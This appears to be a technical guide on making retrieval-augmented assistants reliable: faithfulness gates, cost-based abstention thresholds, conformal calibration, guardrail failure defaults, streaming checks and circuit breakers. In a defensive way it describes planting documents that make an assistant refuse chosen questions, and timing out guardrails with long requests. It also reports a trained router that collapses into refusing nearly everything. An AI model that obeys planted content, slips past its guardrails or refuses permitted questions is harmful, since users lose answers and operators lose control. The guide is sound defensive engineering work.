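Some evidence suggests that a judge model doesn't always favour its own writing. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, GPT-5.1 scored its own answers and Claude Sonnet 4.5's, which were written from the same documents with the same prompt. It gave Claude's answers the higher average in all four pipelines, for example 0.833 against 0.758 in the standard one. This isn't evidence against shared mistakes, because GPT-5.1 wouldn't penalise a mistake that both models made.

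### Does gating make the whole assistant more faithful?

In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, the lowest faithfulness scores were 0.812 for the strictest pipeline, 0.750 for a balanced one and 0.714 for the standard one. These scores are much weaker evidence for strict checking than they look.

These scores come from old deployment logs, not from the study's controlled experiments. Each is the score of the worst answer out of 76, and the researchers ran no statistical tests and made no claim about the cause. Other results in the same logs don't fit the pattern. Another pipeline with strict checking had the lowest score of all, 0.667, while the lowest score for a fast pipeline with no checks was 0.800.

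A controlled experiment gives a better comparison because the researchers kept the search the same while switching two gates on and off, one for unsupported claims and one for answer quality. Average faithfulness was 0.905 with neither gate, 0.894 with both, and 0.881 or 0.887 with only one. It ranged from 0.832 to 0.905 across the experiment's 17 settings, so differences this small may well be noise. With both gates on, 18.6% of answers exactly matched the reference answer, compared with 9.3% with both off, a difference of only about four answers.

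The study's main comparison looks much more favourable to checking. The strictest pipeline averaged 0.916, the balanced one 0.911 and the standard one 0.739. However, each pipeline used its own prompt to write answers. When the researchers had GPT-5.1 answer from each pipeline's retrieved documents with the same prompt, the strictest pipeline scored 0.687, the balanced one 0.765 and the standard one 0.758.

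This second test left out the checks on the draft, so it can't show that they were useless. But since switching those checks on and off made little difference either, much of the original gap may have come from the prompts. Answer length matters too, since scores were about 0.13 lower for each additional 100 tokens (roughly 75 words). The study is also inconsistent about whether the standard pipeline had gates. They are switched on in its specification, but a later analysis gives their absence as the reason for the pipeline's low faithfulness.

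Checking also took time. The strictest pipeline averaged 14.2 seconds per answer, compared with 5.3 for the standard one, though the checks weren't the only difference between them.

The strict pipeline loses needed passages on multi-step questions because its document filter removes them before the model writes the answer. The study's detailed example is the question "In what part of Florida is Tom Denney's birthplace located?" According to one passage, Denney, a guitarist, came from Coral Springs. Another placed Coral Springs in southeastern Florida but didn't mention Denney.

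The filter rejected the second passage as irrelevant and kept only the first. The strict pipeline answered that Denney was born in Coral Springs, Florida, which doesn't answer the question. The balanced pipeline kept both passages and correctly answered that his birthplace is in the southeast.

Both answers received a perfect faithfulness score, so a builder who tracked only that score would miss that the filter in the strict pipeline left the user without an answer. Tests of a gate therefore need to record whether each answer is complete as well as whether it is supported. The study suggests keeping the check on the draft but letting partly relevant passages through the filter, so that the model would receive the second passage.

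## Set the thresholds by what wrong answers and refusals cost

Sufficiency checks and faithfulness gates both need a threshold, and the best setting depends on how much harm wrong answers and refusals do. A builder can estimate those harms and calculate the threshold from them.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a correct answer is worth b, a wrong answer costs c, and a refusal costs r. If the draft has probability p of being correct, answering is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average, while refusing is worth −r. Answering is at least as good as refusing when

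p ≥ (c − r) / (b + c).

Suppose a correct answer is worth b = 1 and a refusal costs r = 0.5. If a wrong answer costs 4, the assistant should answer when the draft is at least 70% likely to be correct. If a wrong answer costs 19, the threshold rises to 92.5%. If a wrong answer costs no more than a refusal, the threshold is zero or lower, so the assistant should always answer.

The threshold also depends on r, the harm done by a refusal. Before the Carolina Guide, students waited a day or two for an adviser to reply. If a delay like that raises r from 0.5 to 2, the threshold at c = 4 falls from 0.70 to 0.40. An assistant that can hand the question to a person straight away has a lower r, so it can refuse more often.

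The rule comes from work on machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters, and can reject unclear ones instead of guessing. Chow (1957) gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits Chow's 1970 paper with the cost-based model that researchers still use.

The rule needs a reliable estimate of p. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. The builder has to estimate a draft's chance of being right from the share of calibration drafts with similar support scores that were right. If 180 of the 200 calibration drafts that the checker scored between 0.7 and 0.8 were right, a new draft that scores 0.75 has about a 90% chance of being right, not 75%.

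The same paper proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. An assistant could likewise have one threshold for questions about fees and another for questions about opening hours, since a wrong fee usually does more harm than a wrong closing time.

### Tests that reward guessing

Many tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In the rule's terms, c and r are both zero, so the bar is zero and a guess is always worthwhile. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this grading is one reason models keep making things up. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit.

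They propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. This is the rule above with b = 1, r = 0 and c = t/(1 − t), which makes the threshold exactly t. A target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9, and a target of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3 (the paper has 2, which doesn't fit its formula).

Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that when the search finds no clear answer, a model that guesses still scores at least as well as one that declines. A builder who compares models or thresholds by accuracy over all questions will therefore tend to choose the one that guesses most. Deducting c for each wrong answer and r for each refusal avoids this.

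### Who pays for a wrong answer

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the operator bore the cost of a wrong answer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel.

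Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and the airline refused to refund the difference. It argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

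Air Canada gave the tribunal no details of how the chatbot worked, so the case isn't evidence about RAG assistants in particular, but it does help estimate c. For example, a correct answer might cost the airline nothing, and a refusal might lead to a phone call that costs it C$10. If one wrong answer in 20 led to a payment of C$812, the average wrong answer would cost about C$41, and the bar would be about 0.75.

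That calculation leaves out customers who never complain. Someone in Moffatt's position loses about C$650 whether or not the case reaches a tribunal. If the airline counts that loss as the cost of each such answer, the threshold rises to about 0.98. An operator that counts only the claims it expects to pay will answer too readily.

### A gate on 10,000 drafts

Suppose an assistant writes 10,000 drafts, of which 1,000 are unfaithful. Its gate withholds 80% of the unfaithful drafts and 8% of the faithful ones. The assistant delivers the other 8,480, so coverage is 84.8%, and selective risk falls from 10% to about 2.4%. However, 720 of the 1,520 withheld drafts were faithful.

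When the gate withholds an unfaithful draft, the user gets a refusal instead of a bad answer, a gain of c − r. When it withholds a good draft, the user gets a refusal instead of a good answer, a loss of b + r. With b = 1 and r = 0.5, the gate is worth having if 800(c − 0.5) is more than 720 × 1.5, so c must exceed about 1.85. Here c is the average harm done by unfaithful answers, including those that happen to be true.

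Suppose a stricter setting catches 90% of the unfaithful drafts but withholds 20% of the good ones. The table shows the total value of all 10,000 outcomes for each of the three options at three levels of c.

| | No gate | Gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers delivered | 9,000 | 8,280 | 7,200 |
| Unfaithful answers delivered | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Drafts withheld | 0 | 1,520 | 2,700 |
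| Coverage | 100% | 84.8% | 73.0% |
| Selective risk | 10% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Total value at c = 1 | 8,000 | 7,320 | 5,750 |
| Total value at c = 4 | 5,000 | 6,720 | 5,450 |
| Total value at c = 19 | −10,000 | 3,720 | 3,950 |

Each option is best at one of the three values of c. At c = 4 the ordinary gate is best, but a builder who compared the stricter gate only with having no gate could adopt it, because it wins that comparison whenever c exceeds 3.5. The stricter gate stops only 100 more unfaithful answers than the ordinary one and withholds 1,080 more good ones, which is worthwhile only if c exceeds 16.7. The builder should compare each setting with the next most lenient one, because most of the benefit may come from the first few increases in strictness.

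The table counts every withheld draft as a refusal. If the gate can repair some of these drafts, withholding does less harm and a stricter setting is easier to justify.

### Risk–coverage curves

A gate's threshold can be set anywhere in its range, and each setting gives one value for coverage and one for selective risk. Plotting these pairs gives a risk–coverage curve. If bad drafts tend to get low scores, selective risk falls quickly as coverage falls. If the scores are no better than chance, the curve is flat, and withholding more answers reduces coverage without reducing selective risk.

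*Beyond Semantic Relevance* has an example of each, from questions for which the search tended to return misleading passages. A standard relevance model had a nearly flat curve because it was often confident about the wrong passage. With the study's own scorer, accuracy rose from 52.6% on all questions to 62.0% on the 80% where the scorer was most confident, and to 78.0% on the top half.

Later refusals also removed correct answers at a higher rate. Out of every 100 questions, the first 20 refusals removed about 3 correct answers, while the next 30 removed about 11. Selective risk was still 22% after all 50 refusals, which would be far too high for many uses.

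*Trust or Abstain?* tested its abstention rule at several thresholds. With Llama-3.1-8B, coverage fell from 84.0% at the loosest threshold to 74.3% at a stricter one, while selective risk fell from 27.1% to 21.0%, so about three-quarters of the additional answers withheld were wrong. With Qwen-2.5-7B, coverage fell from 85.1% to 69.6% and selective risk from 31.1% to 20.0%. Qwen had the higher risk at the loosest threshold but the lower risk at the stricter one, so comparing the two models at a single threshold could mislead.

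Moving the threshold can't produce new correct answers, but improving the assistant can. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant in which adding the full system around a bare model cut the error rate on attempted questions from 51.8% to 10.4%, while coverage fell from 84.4% to 62.8%. Correct answers therefore rose from about 41 to 56 per 100 questions, even though the system attempted fewer. If no point on the curve is acceptable, the builder needs a better search, model or checker.

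Low coverage can be the correct result, as it was when *MuninAI*'s testers asked about references that didn't exist and coverage was near zero. A builder should therefore plot coverage separately for questions the assistant ought to answer.

### From a labelled sample to a guarantee

A curve from a calibration set is an estimate. Suppose people check 600 answers that the gate delivered and find 9 errors, which is 1.5%. If the true rate were 2.6%, a random sample of 600 would contain 9 or fewer errors only about 5% of the time. The builder can therefore say with 95% confidence that selective risk is below about 2.6%.

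The 95% describes how reliable the method is across calibration sets. About one set in 20 will, by chance, contain unusually few errors and give a bound that is too low.

If the target is 2%, this sample is too small to show that the gate meets it. At the same observed error rate, the builder would need to check more than 2,000 delivered answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a procedure that calculates an upper bound on the error rate at each threshold and selects the most lenient threshold whose bound meets the target.

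The labelled answers need to be independent of one another. If 50 of the 600 answers are to the same question about refunds, the set contains less information than answers to 600 different questions, and the true bound is wider.

### Trying many thresholds

Suppose a builder tests 20 thresholds and none of them actually meets the target. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes can be well above 5%. If one does, the builder picks it because its sample happened to contain few errors.

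*Learn then Test* is a general method for avoiding this. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as combining a valid test of each setting with a correction for the number of settings. The simplest correction divides the allowed 5% chance of failure among the 20 thresholds, leaving 0.25% for each. For 9 errors in 600 answers, this raises the upper bound on the error rate from 2.6% to about 3.5%.

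The builder can avoid most of this loss by fixing the order of the tests in advance. The builder tests a strict threshold first, then more lenient ones, and stops at the first one that fails. Each test can use the full 5%, because it runs only if every earlier test passed. But a very strict starting threshold may accept too few answers to pass, which would end the process immediately. *I-CALM* (2026) uses several starting points and divides the allowed chance of failure among them, so five starting points would get 1% each.

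Splitting the labelled data in half is even easier. The builder tries as many thresholds as they like on one half, chooses one, and calculates its bound on the other half. No correction is needed, but the bound comes from half as many labels.

Conformal risk control instead selects a single threshold that keeps the average loss below a target, where the average covers possible calibration sets as well as questions. This guarantee is weaker than a 95% confidence bound for the threshold actually in use. The standard version also needs a loss that never rises as the gate gets stricter. The share of all requests that get a wrong answer meets this condition, but selective risk, the share of delivered answers that are wrong, may not. A stricter gate can raise selective risk if the additional answers it withholds are mostly good.

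### Conformal filtering and the answers it removes

Conformal methods choose a threshold with a stated success rate by ranking the scores in a calibration set. A builder has to check how a method defines success before relying on it, because some methods guarantee only that a set of several responses contains at least one acceptable response. A builder can infer little from that guarantee about the error rate among delivered answers.

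For RAG assistants, researchers have mostly used conformal methods to remove individual claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) builds on Conformal-RAG (Feng et al., 2025). The system splits an answer into claims and scores each claim by how similar a passage is to the question and to the claim. For each calibration question, it finds the threshold needed to remove every unsupported claim. It then ranks these thresholds and picks one high enough to meet the target.

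With 30 calibration questions and a 95% target, the method has to use the highest of the 30 thresholds, so one odd answer can determine how much the system removes from every future answer. With fewer than 19 questions, no finite threshold gives a 95% guarantee, and the system has to remove everything.

The guarantee counts an answer with no claims left as a success. At the 95% target, GPT-4o-mini met the standard on 96.4% of questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. But only 9.7% of its answers had any content left, and 71.7% of those were fully supported. Loosening the target to 80% kept 64.6% of the answers, and 70.3% of those were fully supported. The stricter target removed most of the answers and made the rest hardly any more reliable.

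In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) ran a similar test with an assistant that decides when to search again. They kept Llama 3.1 8B from the first study and replaced GPT-4o-mini with the newer GPT-6 Luna. The table shows GPT-6 Luna's results on Natural Questions.

| Target | Questions that still got an answer | Those answers that were fully supported |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 65.3% |
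| 80% | 79.3% | 78.1% |
| 90% | 51.4% | 84.5% |
| 95% | 17.2% | 89.1% |

The filter worked better here, but at the 95% target it still cut the share of questions that got a fully supported answer from about 65% to about 15%. On the other datasets, up to 60% of questions got an answer at that target.

We can use the cost rule to interpret this table by treating each fully supported answer as correct and again taking b = 1 and r = 0.5. If a wrong answer costs 4, the 90% target gives a better total because the 95% target refuses so many more users. If a wrong answer costs 19, the bar rises to 0.925. Only 89.1% of the answers given under the 95% target are fully supported, so on average even these would not be worth giving.

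Both studies used only 60 questions from each dataset, divided repeatedly into calibration and test halves. The model that wrote the answers also labelled their claims, so it may have missed its own mistakes. The exact figures are uncertain, but the loss of answers appeared with every model and dataset.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a filter releases or withholds whole answers. At the stricter of two settings, the filter released answers to 2 of 2,000 trivia questions, and both were correct. On another set of 500 questions, it released one answer, which was wrong.

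Better scores should reduce the number of lost answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, compared ways of scoring claims. Small entailment models matched or outperformed large language models prompted to rate their confidence, using less than a hundredth of the computation. But at high factuality targets, every scoring method removed many true claims.

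### What breaks the guarantee

All these guarantees assume that future questions and answers resemble the calibration set, but traffic changes. For example, a university assistant calibrated in July will get different questions in the first week of term. Attackers also change the traffic deliberately, by looking for wording that gets a bad answer a high score.

Changing only the model that writes the answers can break the guarantee. The same study by Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one that built RINSE) calibrated a filter on claims written by GPT-4, then applied it to answers from smaller models. The share of answers with only true claims could fall below the target, especially on mathematics problems. Some scorers still met the target with one model, but they removed many more true claims in doing so and performed less well with other models.

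They also replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. The more they replaced, the further the success rate fell below the target. Adding at least as many false claims to the calibration set as the test answers contained restored the success rate, but the stricter threshold left far more answers empty. A builder who calibrates on the worst case to prepare for every change will therefore refuse many more users.

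New documents can have the same effect. If a shop rewrites its returns policy as a table, the checker may score sound answers lower or bad ones higher. The builder can't detect this from the old labels, which describe answers from the old text. The builder should label a new sample after any substantial change to the documents, the model, the prompt or the checker, and a smaller one at regular intervals to catch changes in traffic.

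Wrong labels break the guarantee even when nothing changes. If reviewers found 9 errors in the sample of 600 but missed another 4, the correct bound would be about 3.4% instead of 2.6%. More data doesn't help if reviewers keep missing the same kind of error, because the bound then approaches an error rate that is too low. This is a realistic concern, since RAGTruth's annotators missed many unsupported passages. Having two people independently label part of the sample gives some idea of how many errors they miss.

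### Checks in series

Suppose an assistant has two checks, and each misses 20% of unfaithful drafts. The share that gets past both is 4%, the product of the two rates, only if the checks make their mistakes independently. If both miss the same drafts, the second check catches nothing more and 20% still get through.

Checks usually share some mistakes because some errors are harder to spot. Suppose 500 of 1,000 unfaithful drafts contain obvious errors, which each check misses 2% of the time, and the other 500 contain subtle errors, which each check misses 38% of the time. Each check then misses 20% overall. The first check lets through 10 drafts with obvious errors and 190 with subtle ones. Because most of these 200 drafts have subtle errors, the second check misses about 72 of them, whereas multiplying the two 20% miss rates would give 40.

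If two checks each wrongly withhold 8% of good drafts, together they withhold between 8% and 16%, depending on how many of the same drafts they both withhold. Adding a second check that makes different mistakes from the first catches more bad answers, but it may also withhold more good ones.

The builder should therefore measure errors on the output of the whole system, with all the checks running in their usual order. Changing one threshold changes which drafts the next check receives, so the thresholds need setting together. *BalanceRAG* (2026) does this for a system whose model first answers without documents. The system accepts that answer if its uncertainty is low enough. Otherwise, it retrieves documents and tries again, and it abstains if the new answer is also too uncertain. *BalanceRAG* chooses the two thresholds as a pair so that the error rate among all accepted answers meets one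 target. Ten settings for each threshold make 100 pairs, so correcting for the number of settings tried matters even more.

### When software learns to refuse

A builder can train a program to choose what to do with each question instead of setting thresholds by hand. Nunepalli (2026), in *SLO-Conditioned Action Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave such a program five options. It could retrieve 2, 5 or 10 passages and answer under an instruction to refuse if the passages lacked the answer; retrieve 5 passages and answer without that instruction; or refuse without searching.

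The program gained reward for correct answers and correct refusals, and lost reward for unsupported answers, wrong refusals and processing more text. Nunepalli used two sets of weights, one that favoured quality and one that favoured low cost. Under each set, he used two methods to train the program to predict the best option for each question. One method treated all questions equally, and the other gave more weight to questions where one option was clearly best.

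With the quality weights, the two versions refused 29.5% and 18.5% of 200 test questions. With the low-cost weights, they refused 95.5% and 100%, and answered almost nothing correctly.

The low-cost weights alone can't explain the collapse into refusing nearly everything, though Nunepalli attributes it to heavy penalties for cost and errors that make refusing too attractive. Refusing nearly everything also did badly by the program's own reward. The two versions that did so averaged −0.364 and −0.380, whereas always retrieving two passages under the cautious instructions averaged −0.017 and −0.032 in the same comparisons.

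The training method may be part of the reason, because it taught the program which option wins most often and largely ignored how much a wrong choice would lose. If refusing wins narrowly on most questions and loses heavily on the others, the program may refuse them all. Giving more weight to questions with a clear winner doesn't fix this, because the weight depends on the gap between the best two options. If two ways of answering score almost the same and refusing scores far worse, the question gets little weight even though refusing would lose heavily.

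The study is small, used one inexpensive model and has no confidence intervals, so minor differences mean little, such as the better version's 0.013 lead over the best fixed option with the quality weights. But the collapse is far too large to be chance, and a builder can easily test for it. Before using a trained program, the builder should compare its score with those of three simple rules on the same questions: always answer, always refuse, and always use the cautious instructions. It also helps to set a limit on how many answerable questions the program may refuse, and to reject any version that exceeds it.

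## Decide what happens when a check fails or runs late

A threshold is useful only if the check returns a score, but checks can crash, time out, or return no verdict, as gpt-oss-20B sometimes did when it reasoned at length. The builder needs to decide in advance how the assistant responds in these cases, because otherwise the software's default settings will determine what happens.

### Fail-closed or fail-open

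Suppose the faithfulness gate of a pharmacy's assistant goes down for an hour, and a parent asks about a dose for a child. Failing closed is clearly better here, because the parent then has to phone the pharmacist, whereas an assistant that fails open may give the parent an adult dose.

A council's assistant that answers questions about bin collections and office hours is a different case. Most of its unchecked drafts would be right, and a wrong one would rarely do much harm. If it fails closed in the evening, when no staff are on the phones, residents get no answer.

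The rule for setting thresholds helps with less obvious cases. With b = 1, r = 0.5 and 10% of drafts unfaithful, as before, releasing a draft unchecked is worth 0.9 − 0.1c on average and refusing −0.5, so failing open is better whenever c is below 14. At c = 4, the gate improves the assistant while it works, but the assistant should still answer if the gate breaks, whereas at c = 19 it should refuse.

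This calculation assumes that drafts are as good as usual during the failure. They may be worse if one fault has damaged both the search and the gate. Somebody may also have caused the failure on purpose, for instance by sending a very long request that makes an input guardrail time out. Unchecked requests may therefore be harmful more often than usual, which strengthens the case for failing closed.

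One assistant can have a different default for each check:

| Check that fails | Reasonable default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Input guardrail for dangerous requests | Closed | An attacker may have caused the failure |
| Scope check | Open | Most out-of-scope answers do little harm |
| Sufficiency check | Open while the faithfulness gate works | The gate can still stop an unsupported draft |
| Faithfulness gate | Closed for doses and fees, open for opening hours | The harm from a wrong answer depends on the subject |

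When the gate isn't working, the assistant can also show the retrieved passages without a generated answer. The user has to read more, but the model can't misstate the passages because it writes nothing.

A slow check causes a similar problem. Suppose an input guardrail usually answers in 0.4 seconds but takes more than two seconds for 1% of requests. A fail-closed assistant with a two-second limit would refuse 1,000 of every 100,000 requests, most of them harmless. If delays were independent, retrying each slow check once would reduce the refusals to about 10. In practice, an overloaded service tends to stay slow, and retries add to its load.

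TrueFoundry's gateway software runs its check for attacks at the same time as the model. An assistant that runs a guardrail this way can still fail closed if it holds the answer until the guardrail returns a verdict.

### What providers' software does by default

Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models, fails open. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, "your request still completes without content filtering." The response has the usual success code, 200, and the model's text looks like any other answer. The calling program can detect the missing filtering only by checking the `content_filter_results` field for an error with the message "The contents are not filtered".

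Checking that one field may not be enough. A customer's post on Microsoft's *content filter* forum page includes a response from January 2025 in which content_filter_results was empty. The error was in a second field, content_filter_result, without the final "s". A program that checked only the first field would have found no error and shown the unfiltered text. The post's title describes the error as constant, so it doesn't seem to have been a brief outage. The customer was trying to block a Cantonese term for self-harm, and the block worked on requests but not on answers.

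An empty field may mean that the filter failed, but according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, it can also mean that the customer hasn't turned on the filter's reports or is using a version of the service that doesn't support them. A builder should turn the reports on and release an answer only when it has an explicit "not filtered" verdict for each category of harm. With this rule, the assistant refuses if an error's name or location changes, and somebody is likely to notice.

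Mend's *error handling* guide describes a guardrail library that also carries on by default when a check crashes, and it calls this behaviour "fail-safe". Saltzer and Schroeder's "fail-safe defaults" do nearly the opposite and deny access. Mend's library records the failure in its results, and a strict setting raises an error so that the builder's program can fail closed. Since vendors use these terms differently, the surest way to find out how an assistant behaves is to switch off each check in a trial copy and see whether an answer still appears.

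### Answers that appear word by word

Many assistants stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it. Users start reading sooner, but they may read a mistake before any check has run on it. The builder can hold the whole answer until the checks finish, check it in segments, or show it immediately and retract it if a check fails.

The safest method is to hold the whole answer until the check is complete. F5's *streaming support* guide describes a product that does this and then sends the response in one piece, even when an application requests a stream. The wait may be acceptable for an assistant as quick as the Carolina Guide, but less so for one as slow as the strictest pipeline in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*. A slow assistant can show the titles of the documents it has found while the user waits.

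Amazon Bedrock checks streamed answers in segments by default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* explains that in this "synchronous" mode, the guardrail holds back one or more pieces of the response and scans them before sending them. AWS notes that this adds some delay but gives no figures. Azure's default is similar.

Shorter segments reach the user sooner but need more checks. Bedrock's agents apply the guardrail every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). The refund answer in the earlier example has about 270 characters, so it would need six checks. At the speeds reported in *GLiGuard*, six checks would take about 0.16 seconds with the small classifier and between 2.5 and 2.9 seconds with Qwen3Guard-8B. The user wouldn't notice all of that time if the model kept writing during the checks. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails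 Policy* describes the same trade-off for its gateway, where larger segments mean fewer calls but later enforcement.

Measurements of the delay in live services are scarce. In *Azure OpenAI stream with functions doesn't work*, Gavro (2023) posted a test in which two lines of a response arrived immediately and the other 262 arrived together four seconds later. Microsoft confirmed in a reply that content filtering can affect streaming, especially in Asian languages. But the test also used a feature that makes the model fill in a form, so the filter may not have caused the whole delay.

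Checking an answer in segments works much better for abusive language than for faithfulness. Suppose an answer begins "You can return unused items within 30 days for a full refund" and continues "This doesn't apply to clearance items." A faithfulness gate that checked the first sentence alone might reject it for omitting the exception. A more lenient gate would pass the sentence and, if the exception never came, detect the omission only at the end. Stopping partway can also cause harm, because the user may see a medication dose without the warning that was due to follow it.

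Bedrock's "asynchronous" mode sends each piece of the answer immediately and scans it in the background. When the guardrail finds a problem, it blocks the pieces that follow, but the user already has the earlier ones. AWS doesn't support masking of sensitive information in this mode, so it is a poor choice for an assistant whose documents contain personal data. Text must be masked before it is sent. A design record from TYPO3, a website management system, notes that a verdict to deny "cannot retract a sent stream", so TYPO3's software holds back a short, moving window of text in which it can mask secrets, including any split between two pieces.

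Azure also has an asynchronous mode, in which Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. The refund answer is several times shorter than that, so a customer could read all of it before the warning arrives. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the service sends the first words one at a time before the filter stops the stream. The application then has to remove what it has already shown. Microsoft recommends the mode for uses like internal development tools, and the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. In 2024, Microsoft limited the mode to approved customers, according to its *Content filtering* page from that year, but any customer can now turn it on.

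Some products leave even more to the application. According to Portkey's *Handle streaming output guardrails for client-side decisions*, its gateway checks a streamed answer after the stream ends and sends the result as an extra piece of data. The gateway doesn't act on the result, so if the application ignores a failed check, the user still has the bad answer.

Retraction is tolerable when a few seconds of exposure do little harm, as with a rude word in a writing tool, but it doesn't protect someone who has already read a wrong dose. An assistant with a faithfulness gate should normally hold the whole answer until the check finishes. Microsoft lists Azure's built-in groundedness filter as available only for streamed responses, so a builder who wants that filter has to request a stream and collect the pieces before showing them.

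### A circuit breaker for withheld answers

Failing closed or open settles what happens to one request. If failures continue, a circuit breaker can stop the affected service instead of letting every user run into the same fault. It has three states, and their names come from electrical switches:

- Closed: the assistant works normally while the breaker counts failures. Current flows through a closed switch, so a closed breaker lets answers through, whereas a fail-closed check blocks them.
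- Open: the failures have passed the limit, and users get a substitute for the normal service.
- Half-open: after a pause, the breaker lets a few trial requests through. It closes again if they succeed and reopens if they don't.

A builder can put a circuit breaker on a check that keeps timing out. While the breaker is open, the assistant skips the check and immediately applies its fail-closed or fail-open rule, so users avoid the two-second wait and the overloaded service has time to recover.

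A second breaker can track the share of drafts that the gate withholds. Suppose this share is normally 15%, and the breaker opens when it reaches 25% over the last 200 drafts, which is 50 withheld drafts instead of about 30. The standard error, which measures how far a sample's rate typically differs from the true rate by chance, is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points, so 25% is about four standard errors above normal.

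There is reason to stop the whole service even while the gate is withholding bad drafts, because the gate misses some, and it misses more when there are more to catch. In the example of 10,000 drafts, the gate withheld about 15%. If the same gate withholds 25%, about 24% of the drafts must be unfaithful, and selective risk has risen from 2.4% to about 6%. If it withholds 60%, about 36% of the answers that still reach users are unfaithful.

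The breaker opens sooner when the fault is larger. If the withheld share jumped from 15% to 60%, the breaker would open after about 44 more drafts, or around six minutes at 10,000 drafts a day. If the share rose to only 30%, the breaker would open after about 133 drafts.

A threshold of four standard errors still allows some false alarms. Any one set of 200 drafts has only about a 1 in 6,600 chance of reaching 50 by luck, but the breaker checks a new set after every draft. Even if the gate's decisions were independent, the breaker would open by chance about once in every 140,000 drafts, or roughly every two weeks at 10,000 a day. Real questions come in clusters, such as when a whole class asks about the same exam, so false alarms would probably be more frequent. A short pause before the half-open state limits the harm they do.

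Ordinary software often closes the breaker after one successful trial call, which is too lenient for withheld answers. If a fault makes the gate withhold 60% of drafts, a single trial would still succeed 40% of the time. The builder could instead run 20 trial requests and close the breaker if the gate withholds at most six. A healthy assistant would pass this test about 98% of the time, and the faulty one less than 1% of the time.

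### What the user gets while the breaker is open

Search results are the best substitute for a withheld answer if the search still works, because they may let users find the answer themselves. A fixed page with the most requested facts, such as telephone numbers and deadlines, works even when the search doesn't. Staff can handle unusual questions, but a help desk that normally receives 15% of questions can't suddenly take all of them, so questions on urgent subjects should go to staff first.

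The builder can also open the breaker for only one kind of answer. If the shop's refund policy has disappeared from the collection, the assistant can stop answering questions about refunds and continue with the rest. A narrow breaker detects faults more slowly, however, because 200 drafts about refunds take longer to collect.

Search faults, as well as model faults, can open the breaker, because the gate withholds even sound-looking drafts when the search has supplied the wrong passages. An update may have left out half the documents, or somebody may have changed the embedding model for questions but kept the old embeddings for the documents. An unrecorded rebuild of the database, like the one Mohammadian and Nemati suspected, can have the same effect.

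A set of about 20 fixed questions with known answers helps find the cause. If the search no longer returns the right passages for them, the index is probably broken, and search results would be a poor substitute for answers. If the passages are right but the drafts are wrong, the model or its prompt has probably changed. If the drafts are also right but the gate rejects them, the checker is at fault. In that case, opening the breaker withholds more good answers without making the others safer, and staff may close it by hand. If everything works, users may be asking about something new that the documents don't cover.

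The builder should also set an alarm for when the share of withheld drafts falls too low. When a check fails open, the assistant withholds fewer drafts but doesn't report more failures, so a breaker that counts only failures stays closed. If the gate normally withholds 15% of drafts, the chance that it withholds none of 50 consecutive drafts is about 1 in 3,400, so a run like that is a good reason to test whether the gate is working.

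### When somebody causes the refusals

Someone who can add text to the collection may be able to make an assistant refuse to answer a chosen question. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) shows that a single planted document can be enough. The assistant replies that it lacks the information or that answering would be unsafe, so the attack looks like an ordinary refusal. A company could use it to hide bad reviews of a product, for example. Shafran and colleagues also found that existing measures of a model's safety don't capture how vulnerable it is to this attack, and a test that rewards caution wouldn't reveal the problem.

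The best protection is to control who can add documents and to keep text from the public separate from official policies. Shafran and colleagues also discuss detecting unnatural text, rewording the user's question before the search, and retrieving more documents so that each has less influence. Rewording and retrieving more documents could change the answers to ordinary questions, so a builder should measure those changes as well as the protection. Repeating the fixed questions every day would reveal an attack on one of them. For other questions, staff can look for topics the assistant used to answer questions about but now refuses, then rerun those questions without the most recently added documents.

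A circuit breaker can make deliberately triggered refusals more harmful, because enough of them will shut out everyone else. In the worked example, questions whose answers the gate always withholds would push the overall withholding rate from 15% to 25% if they made up only about 12% of traffic. Limiting how much any one user can add to the count makes this harder. So does using a separate breaker for each topic, which confines the shutdown to the topic under attack.

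### Fail-safe plans in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which can include some assistants, to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but the article doesn't require systems to fail closed. It also requires protection against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its outputs or performance. This requirement could plausibly cover planted documents.

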